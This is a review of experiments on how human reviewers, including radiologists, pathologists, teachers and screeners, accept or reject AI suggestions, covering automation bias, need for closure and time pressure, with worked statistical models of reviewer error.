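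In the radiography experiment *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted each examination before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). If every mistake matters equally, feedback with these effects improves overall accuracy when the AI is right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students.

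Reviewers may change their minds for reasons other than deference to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms. Some had changed a rating because the AI pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. The two reasons were about equally common. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

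Studies that count all decisions often favour assistance for this reason. In a trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists who had been wrong without the AI were right with it in 477 (9.1%) of the AI-assisted diagnoses. More diagnoses improved with the AI than got worse. This is a good result for an organisation that wants more accurate diagnoses, but if it relies on the pathologist to catch the AI's errors, it also needs to know what happened when the AI was wrong.

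### The same mistake from a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because the researchers could show teachers exactly where the mistake was. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list stating whether each of the five answers was correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the exercise deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so it deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from either an AI grader or a human colleague, then asked them for their own mark.

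Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. When they thought a colleague had given it, their own grades were an average of 1.39 points away from the fair grade. When they thought an AI had, the gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and background, and 0.20 points larger without adjustment. When the mark was too lenient, labelling it as an AI's rather than a colleague's made no detectable difference.

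Everyone had the same answer key, so inability to see the error can't explain the label's effect. But the label accounts for only a small part of the error the teachers left uncorrected. The original mark was three points too low. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it left about 1.4 points of that error in place on average, compared with about 1.7 for those who thought it came from an AI. Most of the remaining error therefore came from a reluctance to move far from an existing mark.

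The explanation for the asymmetry is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the harsh-mark effect to perceived ability, because strictness may make a grader look competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions of the experiment, though the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. They gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. The same teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all, yet they changed its harsh marks less.

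In one breast screening experiment, however, reviewers were less likely to go along with a wrong opinion from an AI than with one from a human. Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions when the first reader was an AI and when it was a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct warnings. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because at the chosen threshold it raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

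These two experiments show that professionals don't always trust machines more than people. The teachers gave a harsh mark more credit when it came from an AI than from a colleague, but the screening readers gave a wrong opinion less credit when it came from an AI. Part of the difference may come from what the reviewers had seen of the AI's record. A screening reader who has just seen several false alarms has good reason to doubt the next one, while each teacher saw a single mark and learned nothing about the grader's record.

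### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A reviewer who sees the outcomes of her decisions could, in principle, discover that the AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease, one at a time. They decided whether to give each patient a new drug and immediately learned the outcome. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

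Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels seem correct. Because they treated more of the "sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other. A physician who tracked only each group's recovery rate would have seen the difference that the AI had predicted. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other, and even then chance could easily have misled her. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their recovery rates is around 14 percentage points.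 One physician therefore could not rule out a modest real difference from her own results, and it was reasonable to keep some trust in the label.

The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "sensitive" and 37% of those labelled "insensitive". They then rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for sensitive patients and 47.2 for insensitive ones, when both ratings should have been zero. This error is harder to excuse than in the first experiment, because the physicians had left an average of about 19 "insensitive" patients untreated and seen about 13 of them recover, which was good evidence against the drug.

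Some physicians may have misread the question and rated how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That would give a rating of about 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, and the ratings for the "sensitive" patients were close to that in both experiments. But this misreading can't explain why the ratings differed between the two labels.

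This may not be automation bias in the strict sense. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet users, without presenting the labels as an AI's work, so any authoritative label may have this effect. The physicians also did not know whether the classification had been validated, and many probably assumed it had. The task also left out the medical history and other information that a doctor would normally use to question a classification.

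### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, shown either alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

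The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their performance on average, while the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's. Its predictions improved their performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped when the radiologists were unsure of their own view, but worsened their performance when they were confident in it.

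To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a probability, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction less weight than its accuracy deserved (*automation neglect*), and they treated it as independent of what they already knew, although both drew on the same X-ray.

Invented numbers show how the errors interact. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% after looking at an image, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a score that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the score were independent evidence, she should multiply her odds by 4, to 1 to 1, and raise her estimate to 50%. But the score largely reflects the same shadow she has already considered. Among patients whose images look like this one, the score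 is only 1.5 times as common in those with pneumonia, so the correct estimate is about 27%. A radiologist who overlooks the connection, and also gives the AI only half the weight she thinks independent evidence deserves, multiplies her odds by 2 (the square root of 4) and arrives at 33%, so she moves too far towards the AI despite underweighting it.

The example also shows how this finding can be compatible with the mammogram results. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all its predictions, good and bad, while Taib and colleagues measured what happened when the AI was wrong. A radiologist who gives an AI half the weight it deserves will gain less than she could from its correct predictions, but its wrong predictions will still sway her, making her more likely to miss a cancer that the AI has missed.

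Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, unless training can correct these errors. Their evidence comes from an image classifier, published in 2019, that gave only probabilities. Radiologists might combine their own judgment with the AI's differently if the system could discuss the image.

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed humans. Psychologists call this distrust *algorithm aversion*, and it does the most harm among reviewers who clear alerts.

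### What makes reviewers defer or resist?

Expertise usually reduces deference to the AI. Two imaging studies grouped their readers by experience. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had sometimes mistaken a normal blood vessel for an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

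| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated clear without AI | The same scans rated clear with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Much | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The very experienced readers ignored all the false aneurysms, although each figure for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings. In the mammogram study, even very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion. That study's comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so the difference includes both the help from right ones and the harm from wrong ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, also linked professional experience and self-assurance to less reliance on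 the AI.

General education and enthusiasm for technology do not replace experience of the task. In the grading experiment, the effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology. Some of the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain, but the results do not support choosing reviewers for their technical confidence.

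**The kind of error** also matters, partly because it determines how much work a check takes. A radiologist who doubts a mark can look at that spot, but if the AI has marked nothing, she must search the whole image to find its mistake. This may be why experienced readers in both the breast and the brain studies resisted false marks but missed cancers that the tool had not marked. AuntMinnie reports that Taib and colleagues advised vendors to concentrate on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false marks. But marking more regions also slows readers down. In Taib and colleagues' study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

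*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify independently. People are also more likely to miss errors in such outputs because they lack the knowledge to spot them, and most studies of deference can't separate this from deference itself.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American online workers with no special training to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions by hand. Each person saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and accepted or rejected the statement. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the AI's figure was wrong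 in four of them.

How often people caught the AI's mistakes depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors they could not recognise without understanding the reporting rules. In one further table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% of people handled it correctly. Most rejected the figure, whereas deference to the AI would have led them to accept it. For items like these, lack of knowledge is a better explanation than automation bias, and a less trusting reviewer would not have done better.

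A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. The AI in this experiment was wrong in more than half of the scored tables, which gave people inclined to reject its answers an advantage they would not have in a queue where defects are rare. Vinas and colleagues, however, detected no effect of physicians' attitudes to AI on how they used the labels.

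Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one. The extra step made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra step seems to have shifted the criterion and left sensitivity about the same.

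Two other changes had no meaningful effect. People behaved much the same whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth did not improve participants' work. The bonus was only £0.75, and people who lacked the necessary knowledge could not have earned it by trying harder. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how often people would have made the same mistakes alone.

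According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants who chose between job candidates without AI showed little bias. When they received recommendations from a severely biased system, their choices matched its picks around 90% of the time. Hiring decisions have no answer key, and people may find a recommendation especially easy to accept when they have nothing to check it against.

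### Do explanations help?

An AI that shows its reasons might be easier to check. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* tested this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, in some cases adding a heatmap that showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's output conflict with the case, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases without the heatmap and about 17% with it. The heatmap lets a radiologist check whether the highlighted tissue justifies the verdict. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that less experienced readers benefited more.

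Showing reviewers the model's written reasoning has helped less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood disorders on their own, again after seeing a language model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers frequently stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates were very imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible. A plausible reason the reasoning didn't help is that a language model can write a coherent argument for a wrong diagnosis, so a physician who checks only whether the argument makes sense will miss the error.

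In a 2025 review of 35 studies of automation bias, Romeo and Conti also doubted that explanations are enough. They found that explanations can make users more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate, and that overly technical or misleading explanations may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.

Citations might seem safer, because a physician can open the source and read it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and judged whether each source it cited supported its answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers then looked at the questions on which a physician and the model had disagreed:

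- When the model was right, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they had found a supporting citation and 34% of the time if they had not.
- When the model was wrong, physicians kept to their own correct answer only 35% of the time if they had found a supporting citation, compared with 92% if they had not.

The citations may not have caused all of this. The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to decide that a source supported it. A source can also support a wrong answer, for example if it is out of date or describes a different kind of patient. A physician who confirms that such a source matches the model's answer still has not checked whether the answer is right for the patient.

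## Does a preference for closure lead to early approval?

A reviewer who accepts an AI's answer after opening one supporting source may trust the AI, or she may just want the question settled. Need for closure, the wish for a definite answer, could lead to early approval even among people who don't especially trust AI. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, coming from experiments on how people form opinions and from studies of misdiagnosis.

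### Seizing and freezing

In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster divide the need for closure into two tendencies. *Urgency* is the tendency to want an answer as soon as possible, which leads people to "seize" on early information. *Permanence* is the tendency to want to keep that answer for as long as possible, which leads them to "freeze" on it and resist reopening the question. For example, an insurance reviewer might decide from the AI's summary that a claim is valid, then explain away a date on page six that doesn't fit.

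Someone who wants closure will settle for any answer, so the first one she sees matters a lot. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem found in 1993 that a high need for closure made people harder to persuade if they had already formed a view, but easier if they had not. A reviewer who reads the AI's draft before looking at anything else usually has no view yet.

According to the theory, people want closure more when leaving a question open has drawbacks, as with a deadline, or when thinking is hard or unpleasant, as with noise or fatigue. Researchers have used all three to raise the desire for closure in the laboratory. Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016), in *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better*, object that a deadline doesn't isolate this desire, because it makes people hurry without obviously making them cling to an answer, and it also uses up mental capacity.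 Someone who checks less under a deadline, or because of noise or fatigue, may want closure more or may simply be unable to think as carefully.

Many researchers measure need for closure as a lasting trait. The full questionnaire has 42 statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." *Ambiguity and uncertainty tolerance, need for cognition, and their association with stress*, a study of practising Italian physicians, groups the statements into five parts: preference for order, preference for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity, and closed-mindedness.

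Only some of the questionnaire relates to checking. A reviewer who likes order and predictability may be the most likely to finish a checklist. The decisiveness statements, about making important decisions quickly, seem most relevant to early approval, but Strojny and colleagues left them out because researchers disagree about what they measure. Either a hasty or a methodical reviewer could have a high total score.

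### Do people who want closure search less?

Older experiments suggest that a preference for closure does lead to early approval. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people with a high need for closure consulted less information before deciding, especially when they were already confident. Such people also remembered less of what contradicted their impressions.

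Strojny and colleagues argued that the effect depends on how much spare mental capacity a person has. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed the choices of 74 high school students, who imagined they had inherited a fashion shop and had to decide whether to extend the manager's contract. The students read a mixed report on his year and made a preliminary decision. They then saw the openings of ten opinions about him, five favourable and five unfavourable, and chose up to five to read in full. Some students had to remember a string of eight characters while they chose.

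According to Strojny and colleagues, students with a higher need for closure leaned more towards opinions that contradicted their preliminary decision when they had nothing to memorise. Among students who had to remember a string, those with a higher need for closure preferred opinions that agreed with their decision. The proposed explanation is that an unread contrary opinion is an open question, so a person who dislikes open questions will read it to settle it, if she has the capacity to reconcile it with what she already believes. On this account, a reviewer who hates uncertainty might go straight to the suspicious line in an AI's draft when rested, but avoid it when overloaded.

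There are several reasons to doubt this result. Students who had to remember the string did not rate their task as significantly harder than the others did, so the string may not have taxed them much. In the smaller experiment, in which 65 students rated questions they might ask about a seemingly dishonest stranger, the association was not significant in either group on its own. The regression coefficients in both experiments also have the opposite signs from those the text describes. If the numbers are right and the text is wrong, the students with nothing to memorise were the ones who avoided contrary opinions when their need for closure was high.

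### Premature closure in medicine

Research on diagnosis offers more direct evidence that people stop too early, though not that they do so because they want closure. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber and colleagues found that premature closure was the most common cause of the 100 errors they examined. It was also among the three most common errors in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, where researchers had the physicians' own explanations of their reasoning, and among the three most common biases in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, where physicians looked back on their mistakes.

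These rankings are weaker evidence about stopping than they seem. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* explains that Graber and colleagues drew their cases from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports of errors. A physician who settled on pneumonia after two minutes and was right would not appear among those cases, so they can't show how often early stopping leads to error. Almost any physician who makes a wrong diagnosis has also stopped before reaching the right one, which makes "premature closure" an easy label to apply in hindsight. The categories also overlap. The Japanese survey described anchoring bias as clinging to a first thought without considering other possibilities, which is close to Graber and colleagues' definition of premature closure.

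Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe premature closure as it happened. They gave 12 written cases, based on real patients, to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet started clinical training. Each case had three versions, with a conspicuous misleading detail at the beginning, at the end, or not at all. Every student diagnosed all 12 cases once, four in each version.

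In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer had persistent abdominal pain. His irregular liver, swollen ankles and blood tests pointed to cirrhosis, but a student who seized on his prostate cancer surgery five years earlier might diagnose a recurrence. Students read the history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens at their own pace, and the software timed each screen. Two judges then gave each diagnosis 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

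| Misleading detail | Average accuracy score | Diagnoses that fitted the misleading detail | Seconds per word, whole case | Seconds per word, physical examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.490 | 0.486 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.436 | 0.410 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.463 | 0.466 |

An early misleading detail cut students' accuracy by more than half, and they read the case about 11% faster, or about 8 seconds less out of 74 for a 150-word case. The most telling result is that, after reading the misleading detail in the history, they spent less time on the physical examination, where the findings could have corrected them. When the detail came at the end, reading time did not differ significantly from cases without it.

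This fits the idea that students accepted an early answer and paid less attention to the rest. But the late detail produced almost as many errors that matched it, and the difference in accuracy between early and late details was not significant. A misleading detail can evidently cause most of these errors without shortening the reading time. The contrast in reading time is also less sharp than it sounds, since the figure for late details is exactly halfway between the other two. Al Essa and colleagues compared averages and did not report whether the fastest readings were the ones that ended in error.

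They point out two further limits. First, the instructions may have encouraged the behaviour that the experiment was meant to detect. Students were told to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that a first impression is often correct, although they were also asked not to sacrifice accuracy. Second, faster reading could also reflect confirmation bias, and telling students to read everything would do little for those who read only to confirm a first guess.

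Al Essa and colleagues blame early stopping on misplaced confidence rather than a wish for closure, and see missing knowledge as the deeper cause. They cite their own earlier experiments, in which misleading details had no effect on physicians who knew the findings that distinguish a disease from similar ones. The students' low scores are consistent with this, since even without a misleading detail they were fully correct in at most 27% of cases. A student who doesn't know what an irregular liver suggests has little reason to spend time on it. But the experiment measured neither confidence nor need for closure, so it can't show which made the students read faster.

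### From a diagnosis to an approval

The argument that need for closure leads to wrong approvals has several steps, some better supported than others. The first is that the AI's answer is usually definite and often reaches the reviewer before she has formed a view. This makes it similar to the misleading detail at the start of a case, but it should be easier to seize on, because an AI's draft already states the diagnosis, while the students had to infer a recurrence from an old cancer themselves.

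The next step requires the reviewer to take the remaining evidence less seriously because she already has an answer. Al Essa and colleagues' reading times support this, with the reservations above. But the details in their study were always misleading, while an AI's answer is usually right. A reviewer who reads faster after seeing a plausible answer from a reliable tool may be sensibly judging that an error is unlikely, as in the stopping model, and would do so even if she didn't dislike uncertainty.

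Finally, approving must settle the matter better than rejecting does. If a rejected draft goes back to the AI and returns an hour later for another check, only approval gets rid of it. If a reviewer who rejects an answer has to find the right one herself, rejecting it leaves her with a harder question. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they also had to supply the correct one. A preference for closure could explain this, but so could a dislike of extra typing. If a rejected item goes to a colleague and never comes back, rejecting it gives the reviewer as much closure as approving it, so a preference for closure should not make her more likely to approve.

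A preference for closure could make reviewers who clear alerts either too quick to escalate or too quick to dismiss. The AI's early answer is that something is wrong, so an analyst who seizes on it would escalate too many false alerts. But an analyst who has already closed fifty false alerts that morning may assume each new one is probably false too, and seize on that answer instead. Dismissing the alert also ends the matter, while escalating it may bring questions from a supervisor.

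### Need for closure and AI answers

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured need for closure in people who approve or reject AI output. Researchers who study AI advice more often measure *need for cognition*, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Recent examples are *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, the researchers predicted that people who enjoy thinking would rely on the AI more. Need for cognition is a poor stand-in for need for closure, because people may enjoy hard puzzles for their definite solutions, or dislike hard thinking but be happy to leave a question open.

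Nahar and colleagues came closest to testing the idea. They had 599 American adults complete a six-statement version of the need-for-closure questionnaire and then read an AI's responses to 18 questions, such as whether spicy food causes ulcers. The AI gave equal numbers of true and false answers, and for some participants it declined to answer two or four of the questions. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

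Participants rated true answers higher than false ones on average, but the gap was smaller among people with a high need for closure. It was 0.93 points at one standard deviation below the average need for closure and 0.72 at one standard deviation above. People with a high need for closure did not rate the answers as significantly more accurate overall, so they weren't just more willing to believe the AI. In signal detection terms, the pattern looks more like lower sensitivity than a shifted criterion. A reviewer with lower sensitivity would approve more bad drafts and reject more good ones.

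People who stop reading early would show this pattern, but so would people who read every word and know less about the subject. Nahar and colleagues did not report how long participants spent on each answer, and the task did not involve approving anything. Researchers cannot randomly assign a personality trait, so differences in education or knowledge may also explain the result.

People with a high need for closure were about 1.9 points more satisfied with definite answers than with refusals on the five-point scale, the same gap as for people with a low need for closure. This also counts against the simplest version of the theory. If people with a high need for closure will settle for any definite answer, the gap should have been larger for them. The two groups differed only when they evaluated the system as a whole. People with a high need for closure rated the AI that never declined to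 answer 0.41 points above those that sometimes did, even though half of what it told them was false.

A preference for closure could also lead reviewers to check AI output more closely, because people with that preference may distrust AI. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people with a high need for closure viewed AI more negatively, and people who disliked ambiguity had more negative views of robots. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the more sceptical participants caught more errors.

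In their own survey of 472 adults in Serbia, Jovančević and colleagues found that need for closure did not predict attitudes to AI by itself. In combination with knowledge of AI, it predicted only how useful women considered ChatGPT as a personal assistant. Answers to the five statements measuring need for closure were not very consistent with each other (their reliability was 0.53, and researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the survey could easily have missed a real link.

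### An experiment that would settle the matter

Beck and colleagues' task, in which participants check an AI's figures, would be a good starting point for a study. A week before the task, participants would complete the full need-for-closure questionnaire, a survey of attitudes to AI and a test of the relevant knowledge. During the task, they would open the evidence for each figure one page at a time, so that the software could record what they looked at and when they stopped. Most figures would be correct, and the errors would show only on later pages.

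The experimenters would randomly assign some participants to see the AI's figure at the start and others to see the same figure attributed to a colleague. For a random half of each group, rejecting a figure would end the item, and for the other half it would bring back a revised figure to check. The experimenters could also try to raise the need for closure directly, for example by telling some people that good reviewers reach clear verdicts and others that good reviewers keep an open mind. Strojny and colleagues suggest that giving people a goal this way may avoid the drain on mental capacity that a deadline causes.

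If the wish for closure causes early approval, people with a high need for closure should open fewer pages whether the figure comes from an AI or a colleague, and they should lean towards approval mainly when a rejected figure comes back. If trust in the AI is the cause, people should stop early mainly when they think an AI produced the figure, and their attitudes to AI should predict early stopping better than their need for closure does. If missing knowledge is the cause, the link between need for closure and missed errors should largely disappear among people who know the subject equally well.

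The experiment would have to be large. Nahar and colleagues found an association equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.12, and a study needs about 560 people for an 80% chance of detecting one that small. Comparing the strength of the association between conditions would take more people. Samples of ten mammogram readers or 36 programmers are too small to detect it. People with a high need for closure might also open as many pages as everyone else and still miss more errors. In that case the problem would be how they weigh the evidence, and making them look for longer would not fix it.

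## Does time pressure lead to early approval?

A deadline can make reviewers stop checking early even when they have no particular wish for closure. The programmers who missed silent defects had spent less time on those tasks, but nobody had hurried them, so we can't infer the effect of a deadline from that difference. Experiments in which researchers set the time limit are more informative.

Time pressure may affect reviewers in two ways. It may cause more errors of both kinds, so that a hurried reviewer approves more bad drafts and rejects more good ones. It may also make reviewers favour approval, so that wrong approvals account for most of the increase in errors. The second effect is worse for an organisation that uses reviewers as a safeguard, because wrong approvals are harder to correct later than wrong rejections.

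### A decision between two boundaries

Psychologists often model a quick choice as a running total of evidence that moves between two boundaries, in this case "approve" and "reject". The total drifts towards the correct answer at an average of 1 unit per unit of time, while random noise of strength 1 pushes it back and forth. The reviewer decides as soon as the total reaches a boundary, which is sometimes the wrong one.

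Suppose the boundaries are 2 units apart and the reviewer starts 40% of the way from "approve" to "reject", because she expects most drafts to be sound. If a is the distance between the boundaries and z is the distance from her starting point to "approve", the chance that she approves a defective draft is:

(e^(−2z) − e^(−2a)) / (1 − e^(−2a))

Replacing z with a − z gives the chance that she rejects a sound draft. A reviewer in a hurry settles for less evidence, which brings the boundaries closer together.

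| Reviewer | Distance between boundaries | Starting distance from "approve" | Wrong approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, starts at 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 19% | 7% |
| Hurried, starts at 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 36% | 19% |
| Unhurried, starts in the middle | 2 | 1.0 | 12% | 12% |
| Hurried, starts in the middle | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 27% |
| Hurried, starts 0.2 units from the middle | 1 | 0.3 | 48% | 13% |

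Halving the distance cuts the average time spent checking a sound draft to about a third and makes both kinds of error more common. At either speed, the first reviewer is more likely to misjudge a defective draft than a sound one because of her starting point. A reviewer who starts in the middle is equally likely to misjudge either kind, hurried or not. In signal detection terms, haste roughly halves the first reviewer's sensitivity (d′ falls from 2.3 to 1.2) and hardly changes her criterion.

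The model even predicts fewer approvals under pressure. In a shift of 200 items with 4 defects, the unhurried reviewer who starts at 40% would reject about 14 of the 196 sound items, and the hurried one about 38. If real reviewers reject fewer items when hurried, noisier judgment can't be the whole explanation.

The last row of the table shows one way haste could bias a reviewer toward approval. Her starting point may reflect a belief she holds before reading, such as that this AI is usually right. In the first row, that belief moves her starting point 0.2 units from the middle toward "approve". If being busy doesn't weaken the belief, her starting point shifts by the same 0.2 units when the boundaries are only 1 unit apart. The shift has a larger effect there, and she approves 48% of defective drafts.

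Time pressure can also make one kind of error more common than the other when approving and rejecting require different work. A reviewer often approves because she has searched for a defect and found none, as in the earlier stopping model. In that model, cutting the check from 4.6 minutes to 2.3 raises the share of missed defects from 10% to 32% and causes no false rejections. Finally, the rules may treat an unfinished check as an approval.

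### Hurried searches

Luggage screening is a task of this kind, since a screener clears a bag after failing to find a threat. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested 45 novices on X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they inspected. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a limit of 5 or 10 seconds per image.

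The 5-second group's miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the 10-second group's, and its false-alarm rate was 4.0 points higher. Its sensitivity was lower (1.96 against 2.81), as the two-boundary model predicts, but its criterion was also nearly neutral (c = −0.05), while the 10-second group leaned towards reporting a threat (c = −0.24). On bags without a weapon, the 5-second group moved the mouse faster but still uncovered less of the image before stopping.

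Both claims therefore seem to hold in this task. However, the program counted a missing answer as "no threat", and participants knew this. One person in the 5-second group never pressed a key for a bag without a weapon and let the time run out instead. Some of the shift may come from this rule rather than from a change in judgment. A review queue that releases items automatically after a deadline has the same rule, so its wrong approvals could increase even if its reviewers' standards stayed the same.

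### Do hurried people rely more on the machine?

If time pressure makes reviewers rely more on an AI, they will approve more of its bad drafts, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites two studies with opposite results. Stephen Rice and colleagues' *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, while a 2022 study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey found that they depended on it less. In the luggage experiment, participants had an automated aid for half of the images, and time pressure did not detectably change how much they depended on it.

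The studies may disagree partly because their aids and time limits differed. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied both the time available and the aid's reliability in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. People under pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. The luggage researchers point out that earlier studies used much tighter limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their aid was right only 85% of the time, and participants were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to follow it more closely.

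In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults pairs of face photos for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a second answer without seeing the photos again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and in 14.8% after a 10-second look.

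This is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. As Hua and colleagues point out, people's first answers were less accurate when they were hurried (about 37% were wrong after 2 seconds, compared with 32% after 10), so the system contradicted them more often. As a rough estimate, participants accepted the system's answer in a little under half of these disagreements at both speeds.

Hurried participants also did not accept significantly more of the system's errors. The system's wrong verdicts reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. But the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to tell whether this difference is real.

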